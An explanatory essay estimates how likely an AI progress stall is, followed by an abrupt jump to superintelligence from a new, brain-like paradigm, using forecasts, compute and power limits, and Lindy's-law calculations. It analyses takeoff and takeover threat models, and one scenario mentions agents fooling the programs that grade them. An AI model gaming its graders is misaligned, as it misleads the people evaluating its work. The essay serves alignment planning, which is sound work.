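# Planning alignment research for AI that arrives late but abruptly

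## What a long stall followed by a sudden jump would look like

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Most of it now concerns large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train an LLM to predict human text, then adjust it with further training. Most of the field expects smooth progress, in which powerful AI develops from LLMs in steps and researchers can study each step before the next. A minority expects LLMs to level off and a different kind of AI to arrive later and overtake people within months. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, has written the fullest account of such a jump. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) places himself outside the smooth-progress camp, which he says includes more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance.

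### What counts as a paradigm

A paradigm is a basic way of building AI, with its own learning method and its own relation between computing power and ability. The current paradigm is LLMs. An LLM stores what it learns in parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts as the model processes data. For a decade, developers improved these models mainly by making everything bigger. The computing power used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. Since 2024 developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching answers that a machine can check, as in mathematics and code. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as a departure from the previous paradigm, but it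 falls within the same paradigm under the stricter definition given here, because the model still starts from what it absorbed from human text.

A change in the strict sense would replace the learning method itself, and the field's view of how AGI might be built has already shifted that way once. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task a capable person can, though writers differ on how capable it must be.) *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay on OpenAI's strategy, quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who says that a few years earlier the likely path seemed to be agents that learned from scratch in games, maximized simple scores and had almost no knowledge of human values. Leike thinks LLMs turned out easier to work with because they start with a lot of knowledge about what people want.

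Byrnes expects the next paradigm to undo that piece of luck. His candidate, which he calls brain-like AGI, would learn the way he thinks the human brain does, mainly from its own experience and reward, without imitating text. He compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started from scratch and had to learn to play at human level. He counts a system as AGI only if it can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human stepping in. His scenario allows LLMs to keep improving, as long as they fall short of that bar.

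### Date and speed

When powerful AI arrives and how fast it arrives are separate questions. People in the field call their estimates of the arrival year "timelines". Speed here means the length of the warning period, which runs from the first clear sign that a new system matters to the moment it becomes dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arranged the possibilities in a two-by-two matrix, with AGI soon or far off on one axis and a slow or fast "takeoff" from the first AGI to much stronger successors on the other.

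Of the four combinations of early or late AGI and gradual or abrupt progress after it, Altman thinks early and gradual is the safest. *AI 2027*, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes an early and abrupt rise. In it, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) recall in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI moves within a single year from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in essentially every field of thought. A late and gradual rise would offer as much time during the rise as an early and gradual one and more time before it, and the essay on OpenAI's strategy concedes that it would be the better choice if one could simply choose it. In the remaining combination, late and abrupt, years of apparent calm end in a jump.

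The matrix leaves out one difference between the two abrupt cases. *AI 2027* attributes the speed to AI systems that do AI research, and its dangerous final model descends directly from models that researchers can already study. Byrnes attributes the speed to a new paradigm, so the dangerous system has no such ancestors. This difference may matter more for planning alignment research than the date the system arrives.

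AI's arrival date and the speed of its takeoff also affect each other through what the field calls an overhang, meaning chips, data or knowledge that accumulate unused and let a new method advance quickly once somebody finds it. More chips accumulate the longer the wait, and a moratorium on large training runs adds to the overhang directly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* therefore argues that moving faster now could make takeoff slower and safer later, while few companies are involved and coordination among them is still feasible. A commenter replied that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. That reply is strong on Byrnes's assumptions. If the next paradigm can run on hardware that is already common, the overhang exists today, and speeding up LLM development would not use it up.

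### Where a stall would start from

AI in December 2026 is already very capable. The research group METR rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in the time a human expert would need, and usually reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). On software tasks, that length was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, although Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second figure. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information. Hobbs and colleagues report that in 2025 AI systems had already performed at gold-medal level in the International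 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for pre-university students, and in the world finals of a programming contest for university teams. Results are weaker where no machine can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times higher than what OpenAI sees in its internal work, at 80% reliability, and 41 times higher than what Google sees.

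Forecasts of a stall have quickly become outdated. Hobbs and colleagues, using information up to October 2025, described a scenario in which progress stops soon after that year. They assumed that AI systems would level off at tasks twice as long as they could then handle, which for software meant about four hours in 2030. Models passed four hours within months. A stall that began in 2027 would leave AI at a much higher level, and programmers, alignment researchers, and people looking for the next paradigm would have capable assistants during the plateau.

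It is unclear how much those assistants would change this scenario. In mid-2025, Byrnes expected LLMs to remain a convenience for researchers, like software libraries and search engines. That already looks like an underestimate, since METR has estimated that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

### From plateau to jump

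In this scenario a leap follows a slowdown, whereas official scenarios tend to treat the two as alternatives. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its five futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by that year, and the OECD paper uses a similar scale with four levels. With a horizon of 2030, a stall looks like the mild outcome.

In the first stage, a plateau, the best models hardly improve, but companies keep building them into products and more people use them. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then settled at around 500 knots because drag made anything faster impractical. In the plateau scenario of *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), developers run short of data, agents learn to fool the programs that grade them, American investment dries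 up, and the focus shifts to smaller and cheaper models that people run on their own machines. Byrnes imagines a similar mood, in which people take LLMs for granted and complain about them, as they do with their phones, while "AGI" becomes little more than a marketing term.

During those years, a small group is working on another way of learning. It attracts little money or interest until it can do something LLMs can't, because LLMs can already do so much. Byrnes compares it to probabilistic programming, a niche approach that wins a few benchmarks and has some commercial uses and enthusiasts. The future paradigm might look like that until very late, and might even be profitable in robotics without anyone seeing it as a route to AGI.

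Then it crosses a threshold, either by doing intellectual work that LLMs cannot do or by convincing many people that it leads to AGI soon. Byrnes guesses that superintelligence is only 0 to 30 person-years of research away from this point, whereas *AI 2027* estimates millions. He thinks that when a system can't gain human competence by imitation, most of the hard research has to be done before it is useful at all. He puts the calendar time at zero to two years, since a single training run might pass both this threshold and the one for superintelligence in the same week.

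Outsiders might see even less. Because computing would cost so little, the developers would have little need for early revenue, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the current version than preparing it for release. Byrnes thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive before anyone has deployed the new paradigm, perhaps before its developers have finished testing it. They could deliberately slow down if they had a long lead and kept the algorithm secret, but he thinks this would add months, not years.

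### Stalls of different kinds

The sequence starts with a stall in capability, a period of years in which the most capable systems improve much more slowly than they did from 2023 to 2026. People easily confuse this with a fall in investment or a government-imposed pause. Either can cause a stall, as Hobbs and colleagues note, but a stall can also happen for purely technical reasons while spending is high and public acceptance is broad.

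The cause of a stall affects how many chips accumulate and how hard researchers look for a new method. If the current method reaches its limits while investment continues, the overhang grows as data centres add chips, and the search speeds up because well-paid researchers have every reason to look for something new. A collapse in investment would slow the build-up of chips, but it would do less to stop a paradigm that somebody can develop on a few machines. A legal pause on large training runs would hold back LLMs but not small experiments, and Byrnes believes the dangerous work consists of researchers playing with toy models and publishing the results. He adds that these researchers can present themselves as allies of the campaign against LLMs, since they don't much like LLMs either.

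### The contrast with smooth progress

The table sets Byrnes's version of the jump beside the assumption that most alignment plans make.

| | Smooth progress | Stall, then jump |
|---|---|---|
| Length of warning | Years, with a new model to study at each step | Two years at most, possibly none |
| Computing power needed | Very large data centres, growing with each generation | About one gaming graphics card to train a human-level system; ten data-centre chips in practice |
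| Number of possible builders | A handful of companies | Tens of thousands, all over the world |
| Experience gained from deployed systems | A great deal; regulators and users adapt as they go | Little or none with the new paradigm |
| How far today's models resemble the dangerous ones | Closely; they are direct ancestors | Perhaps very little; the learning method differs |

The right-hand column is an extreme case. The figure of one graphics card is a guess based on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, and he says he does not defend it in the essay. The first commenter on the essay expects weaker versions to come earlier, on much larger clusters and in combination with LLMs, which would give more warning and mean fewer builders. A late jump could easily fall between the two columns, with a new learning method that still needs a data centre. A planner would then face unfamiliar systems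 but have only a few companies to deal with, and many policies that Byrnes's version rules out would be worth trying.

### One branch of a plan

Many forecasters now expect no long wait. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. A few months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

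Others leave far more room for delay. Byrnes's mid-2025 guess for the next paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has put his median for the full automation of remote work at 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, has a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% range from 3 years to 100. These dates aren't exactly comparable because the targets differ, and Ord wrote before the November update. But his main point still holds. When informed people disagree this much, a plan should cover the whole spread of dates. He would give the early dates extra weight, because the world is least ready for them, and still keep some effort for projects that take five years or more to produce results. Preparing for a late and abrupt arrival is one of those longer projects, and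 how much effort they should get depends first on how likely a stall is.

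## Estimating how likely a long stall is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopts the OECD's four scenarios for 2030 and calls all of them plausible, including the one in which gains stop soon after 2025. "Plausible" is too vague to set a budget by. A planner who wants a number can multiply three estimated probabilities: that AGI doesn't arrive within the next few years, that progress then slows sharply, and that the slowdown lasts at least five years.

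AGI could arrive late without a stall if AI improves steadily until 2040. Forecasts of AGI's date therefore give only an upper bound on the probability of a stall.

### The chance that AGI comes first

The shortest current forecasts imply a low upper limit on the probability of a long stall. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, from which they derived a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. The result surprised them. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence, but even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November.

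Most of the methods behind the November figures extend a recent trend, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has taken over. They give arrival dates for the superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods show what would happen if the trends continued, but they are weak evidence about whether the trends will continue.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had a much wider spread early in 2026. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord reports Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the probability by US presidential term: 28% for the term ending in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

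On those shares, if AGI does not arrive this decade, much of the remaining probability falls far in the future. If it has not arrived by January 2029, the chance that it arrives in the next term is 35 out of the remaining 72, or 49%. If it has still not arrived by January 2033, the chance for the following term drops to 35%, and the chance of a longer wait is 65%. The AI Futures Project explained part of this in a reply to a reader: computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years, so the same amount of progress takes longer.

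Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038, gives a stall more probability. He gives transformative AI only about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Surveys of researchers give even later dates, but they deserve little weight. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably automate every occupation, so most of the 69-year gap comes from how the questions were worded.

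Individual forecasters also change their estimates a lot. Kokotajlo's median forecast was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

### Limits on power, chips and money

Many people expect developers to find it harder to keep adding computing power, or "compute", around 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether electricity, chip production, data or the unavoidable delays within a training run could limit the growth of such runs. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, argues that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons that growth might not continue.

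Growth in training compute is already set to slow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Companies can make up the difference for a while by running training for longer and by using a larger share of their chips for it, until they are using all of them. Training runs can't get much longer, because runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that leading developers will reach that limit around 2027.

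Larger computing projects also take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its returns. That would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. It also notes that companies can beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

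Electricity may be the hardest limit to get around. Goldman Sachs has identified the grid as AI's biggest bottleneck, according to Mills (2026) in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026) cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. Another five years at that pace would require 500 gigawatts, more electricity than all American customers buy today. So the present rate of expansion could easily last until 2030, but probably not until 2035. The leading companies are still growing faster than the industry. OpenAI expects its capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

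How much would slower growth in compute slow AI itself? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a simple model to find out. An AI system's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips, so a shortage of chips slows progress twice. If the length of tasks AI can do and the compute behind it have both grown at steady rates, as they did from 2019 to 2025, the model reduces to a single rule:

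growth in task length = constant × growth in research compute

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of task length halves too. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. After allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, a single straight line explained about 91% of the variation, although progress flattened somewhat among the largest models. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they found that AI would handle month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

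Those dates already look too late. If GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a working week, month-long tasks are two doublings away. At the study's rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach them in early 2028. The size of the slowdown is more useful to a planner than the dates. At seven months per doubling, task length grows about 380-fold in five years. If compute growth halves, task length still grows about 20-fold, which is a marked slowdown but hardly a plateau.

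The model also assumes that research labour, human or artificial, does not limit progress, but METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research is evidence against this. Research done by AI could make up for some of the missing chips. Limits on power and chips therefore make slower progress around 2030 likely, but a long stall would require another cause as well.

### A market crash

A crash could cut investment much faster than a crowded power grid could. According to Horton, AI companies are putting an estimated $800 billion a year into data centres. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expects more than $10 trillion of total AI investment by the end of the decade. His podcast discusses whether borrowing on that scale could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries with little stake in AI.

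Lenders were generous until at least the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, could announce $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025. Investors lent nearly that much, mostly against Anthropic's promises of future payments. They committed $34.5 billion to one chip purchase, and Broadcom, a supplier, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of it. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unprotected part pays 8.5%. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

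That analysis dates from August, before AI shares fell in the autumn. The arrangement it describes is also weak in a crash, because if an AI company stopped paying, Broadcom or Google would have to cover losses just as it lost a customer. Spending shows no sign yet of falling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but Anthropic's latest figure covers the third quarter, too early to reflect the autumn falls. Demand is also reassuring. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimates that demand for the text that AI models process and produce is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which means many chips would still have paying users after share prices fell.

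A crash would have to be long as well as deep to cause a five-year stall. If it froze spending on chips at the current level, the chips already installed would keep working and each dollar would still buy more computing power every year. Epoch finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If that continued, a year's spending would buy about seven times as much computing power after five years. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, if task length kept growing in proportion to compute, AI could then handle tasks about seven times as long. That would be a stall compared with 380-fold growth. But spending would have to stay flat for all five years, and the surviving companies would have good reason to invest again once AI earned money. A one-year collapse followed by recovery would delay progress by only a year or two.

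### Limits of the method itself

LLMs might also stop improving no matter how much companies spend on them. Two well-known sceptics disagree about what is missing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) but won't be an LLM, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

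A shortage of text is one reason to expect a limit. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a very large model trained in 2026 could make good use of 400 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, much of it low-quality text. Developers can train on the same text about five times with little loss, which postpones the problem by a few years at most. Reinforcement learning also makes them less dependent on text.

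Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about AI's limits, because AI has overcome so many supposed limits in the last ten years. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, he named two that he still found plausible: AI systems don't learn continually from their work as people do, and they need far more data than people to learn the same thing. He thought either problem might be solved within a few years. He also doubted that they would prevent AI from automating most AI research. If AI did automate that research, it could look for solutions to both problems itself.

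Current measurements support Kokotajlo's view. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for comparing models, have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. LLM progress has not slowed so far, but reasoning models were a new source of progress, and developers can't count on finding another when this one runs out.

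### How long the wait for a new paradigm could be

If LLMs do stop improving, the length of the stall depends on how soon something replaces them. Scott Alexander takes up that question in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and so is too far off to worry about. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will likely last about as long again as it already has.

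The rule follows from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. Let T be the years since the last advance and t the years until the next. The share of the gap that has passed is T/(T + t), and under the assumption it is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The chance of waiting longer than t years is therefore

P(wait longer than t) = T/(T + t)

LLMs are based on the transformer, a network design from 2017, so T is nine years for an advance of that size. The chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or one half, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, so the chance of an advance within three years is 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years. Extending his calculation to other advances on his list shows how much the estimate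 depends on which advance is chosen.

| Last advance of the size needed | Years since | Median wait | Chance of waiting over 5 years | Chance of waiting over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering (2024) | 2 | 2 years | 29% | 17% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 years | 64% | 47% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 years | 76% | 62% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 59 years | 92% | 86% |

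Alexander's point still holds. Even if AGI needs another breakthrough like the transformer, a 36% chance of getting one within five years is far too high to ignore. But the same formula gives a 64% chance of a longer wait, and a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years. Used on its own, the formula supports preparing for a long stall as much as worrying about a short one.

It is doubtful whether the rule applies at all, and there have been too few gaps between breakthroughs to test it. In 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, it would have given a median wait of nine years, but deep learning took another 34. In 2016, six years after deep learning, it would have given a median wait of six years, but the transformer came the next year. The rule would have given a 21% chance of waiting at least 34 years in the first case and a 14% chance of waiting at most one year in the second, so neither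 result refutes it.

Alexander treats the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait because today is not a random moment. He notes that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and that AI will soon help them. He also expects companies to have alternative methods "lying around" that they can try within months if LLMs stop improving. They could scale up a promising one quickly because they already own the chips, though that doesn't settle how abruptly it would overtake people.

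His upper bound is less secure than he suggests. He says himself that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, which means that much of the growth in research staff has gone into LLMs. A method as important as the transformer might also fall short of AGI, as the transformer would have in this scenario. Nobody can tell in advance whether any existing method would work.

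The timing of the stall also matters. If LLMs level off in 2029, a five-year stall requires that no replacement arrive before 2034, eight years from now. The formula puts the chance of that at 9/17, or 53%. A somewhat lower figure seems reasonable because more researchers will be searching, with capable AI to help them, though anyone who agrees with Marcus should choose a higher one.

### A range for planning

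The table combines these estimates for a stall that begins by the end of 2031. The inputs are judgements based on the evidence above, and each is conditional on the earlier rows having come true.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not reach AGI by the end of 2031 | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Progress slows sharply | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| The slowdown lasts five years or more | 40% | 50% | 65% |
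| All three | 4% | 11% | 25% |

In the first row, the low figure follows the November forecasts, and the high figure is Ord's four in five, lowered to account for the evidence since he wrote. The second row reflects a probable shortage of power and chips, which would usually be too mild to cause a long stall by itself, and the less likely possibilities of a long crash and a limit to the method. The third row starts from the Lindy estimates and allows for a faster search and for crashes that end when investors return.

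A defensible range is therefore about 5% to 25%, with a best guess near 10%. Some informed people's estimates will fall outside it. Someone who keeps Ord's 80%, thinks LLMs have an 80% chance of hitting a wall and accepts the 64% for a transformer-sized advance gets 41%. Someone who fully trusts the November forecasts would estimate less than 4%. These figures exclude stalls caused by governments halting large training runs, which planners should estimate separately.

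The next two years should narrow the range. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, the November forecasts will have been wrong and the first row should rise. As a rough guide to the size of the rise, Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution put the chance of no expert-level AI by January 2033 at 37%, which would become 51% if none had arrived by January 2029. LLM-based systems that learn continually from their own work would lower the second row by removing one of the more plausible limits. A default on one of the large chip loans would raise it, especially if lenders then refused to finance new data centres.

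Slower growth in the Epoch index would also raise the estimate, but its interpretation would depend on whether training compute was still growing. If the index's growth fell from 14 points a year to 6 while compute kept growing, the method would be the likely cause, and the Lindy figures would become the best guide to the length of the stall. If compute growth slowed too, money or electricity would be the likelier cause, and progress could resume with the same kind of AI once companies had more chips.

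## Judging how abrupt the arrival could be

If AI progress stalls until companies can afford more chips, the stall ends gradually, because LLMs then improve at a pace people have already experienced. An abrupt end requires a new paradigm that overtakes people within about two years. Byrnes argues for this in four steps: a much stronger way of learning exists, it needs very little computing power, getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence takes little research, and that research takes little time.

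### The brain as evidence

Byrnes cites the human brain as proof that a better method exists. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a nearly uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what these units do. He argues that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that does everything the cortex does, and nobody has written such a program. The design also has to be fairly simple, because it fits into a small genome and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with that one design invented farming, computers and rockets.

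The brain doesn't seem to manage this by imitation. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes expects that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would not create one.

A commenter on the essay doubts that much about the cortex remains to be discovered, citing the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks AI models have already uncovered many of its secrets. The commenter adds that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which may suggest that scale matters more than design. The brain proves that something can learn to run a company from far less text than an LLM reads, but not that one compact idea explains the difference, and Byrnes's later steps depend on something close to that.

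He also bases his compute estimate on the brain. He guesses that training a human-level system would take a thousandth of the compute that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his figure is around 2 × 10²². Another commenter estimates that a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. That much compute cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030, so a university laboratory could afford the compute in either estimate.

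Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, expects the first systems that match top experts to be far less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. At 2025 prices, training one that inefficient would cost $200 million, which only a large company could pay. Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, how many developers could build such a system depends on how inefficient the first working version is.

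### Why little research might remain

Byrnes expects LLMs, which get a head start by imitating text, to level off near the limits of the human knowledge in that text. He thinks anything that could stop a system without that head start from passing human level would already have stopped it from reaching human level. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to play like a skilled human and little more to play far better. Developers can also improve a human-level program in ways that don't work on people, for example by adding neurons, running it faster, or copying it and merging what the copies learn.

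Byrnes compares this route with the one in *AI 2027* by using a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

speed of improvement = research effort ÷ difficulty of improving

In *AI 2027*, further progress gets harder, but research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Byrnes expects progress to be easy from the first impressive result onwards, so it would be fast even with a constant number of researchers. Training runs would add little delay. He expects each to last a couple of weeks, so about fifty could run one after another in two years.

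Greenblatt objects that simple ideas can take a long time to perfect. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but researchers needed many years to develop it. Byrnes asked what all that research had consisted of, and later answered in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He relies on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues re-examined an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations from small models and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. According to the team's summary, MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the improvement came from innovations that help more as models grow, mainly the transformer.

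Byrnes concludes that the core learning method has improved less than tenfold since the transformer, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model at a time, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes, and 2 for whatever the study missed. If so, researchers get close to the best version of a method soon after they find it, and a new paradigm would not need thousands of person-years of refinement. He calls this weak evidence and says he has never trained an LLM.

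Parts of the same history count against Byrnes. If the best innovations help mainly in large models, someone experimenting on a gaming GPU could easily overlook the right one. A reader of the post's earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, also objected that he sets aside reinforcement learning, which made advanced mathematics and programming possible for LLMs. The objection is serious because a brain-like system would depend on reinforcement learning, and because the first reasoning models appeared seven years after the transformer, so large gains can evidently come late in a paradigm.

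### The case for a bottleneck

*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes the best-known argument for a gradual rise. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished version, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system will already transform the world. As a test, he predicts that world output will double over four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles in one year.

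Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent advocate of the sudden-jump view, went through the essay line by line in a published 2021 discussion with Christiano. He accepts that worse versions come first but denies that they need to have much effect. He points out that the first nuclear pile was already close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did, and that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano responds that chimpanzees have so little effect because evolution never selected them for usefulness, whereas AI developers will aim for it at every step. Yudkowsky answers that a few changes to a chimpanzee-like brain still brought ability in many fields at once, so there must be designs that a few changes can improve this broadly.

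The chimpanzee example shows that a jump is possible, but not how many half-working designs engineers would build along the way. Byrnes addresses that question by arguing that an ingredient that easily brings large gains can't be what holds progress back. A gradual rise would require some other ingredient that is slow to get right, and without which AI could still achieve impressive results but not superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one, and he adds that if researchers did get stuck, they could search about 100,000 neuroscience papers for the tricks they were missing.

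Greenblatt's candidate is efficiency. If the first human-level system needs a thousand times as much compute as a brain, the time it takes to remove that waste depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of this differ enormously. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, removing the waste would take almost seven years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Yudkowsky's research institute MIRI, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, which would shorten the time to roughly two years. All these rates come from LLMs, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds weak evidence that past rates are a poor guide to future ones.

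Greenblatt also questions the lesson of AlphaZero. He puts the gap between a skilled player and a strongly superhuman one at about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability. AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, so he estimates that it needed 30 to 300 times more compute to close the gap. For future AI near the top of the human range, he expects a gain of only 1.2 per tenfold increase, which would require about 38,000 times more compute. At AlphaZero's rate, a team that had reached a skilled human's level with ten chips would need 300 to 3,000 chips to close the gap, and could rent them almost at once. At the slower rate it would need 380,000, which is a very large data centre.

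Another commenter suggests the brain may combine about 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small improvements, so each innovation must have been useful by itself, and researchers who find only a few should get a partly capable AI. Byrnes replies that such a system would not impress anyone until it did something LLMs can't.

His reply implies that the length of the jump depends partly on when people start measuring it. The better LLMs are when they level off, the later a new method overtakes them, and the less time is left before superintelligence. LLMs are already so capable in 2026 that people who wait for the new method to beat them would get only a short warning, even if the method had been improving steadily for years.

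Developers might also make the arrival less abrupt by combining the new method with LLMs or by adding imitation, as Greenblatt expects. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. He points out that people ask about things they don't understand, and a reflex to repeat those things would hinder their learning. He may be right, but companies that own both kinds of system would have good reason to try.

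In response to the essay, Greenblatt estimated about a 10% chance that a jump worth at least two years of AI progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one happens at any time before extremely powerful superintelligence. He gave about a 3% chance to a version close to Byrnes's extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 data-centre chips goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks.

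### Jumps in earlier technologies

If a far better method existed, someone might have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely leap ahead through an idea people could have had years earlier, but he lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

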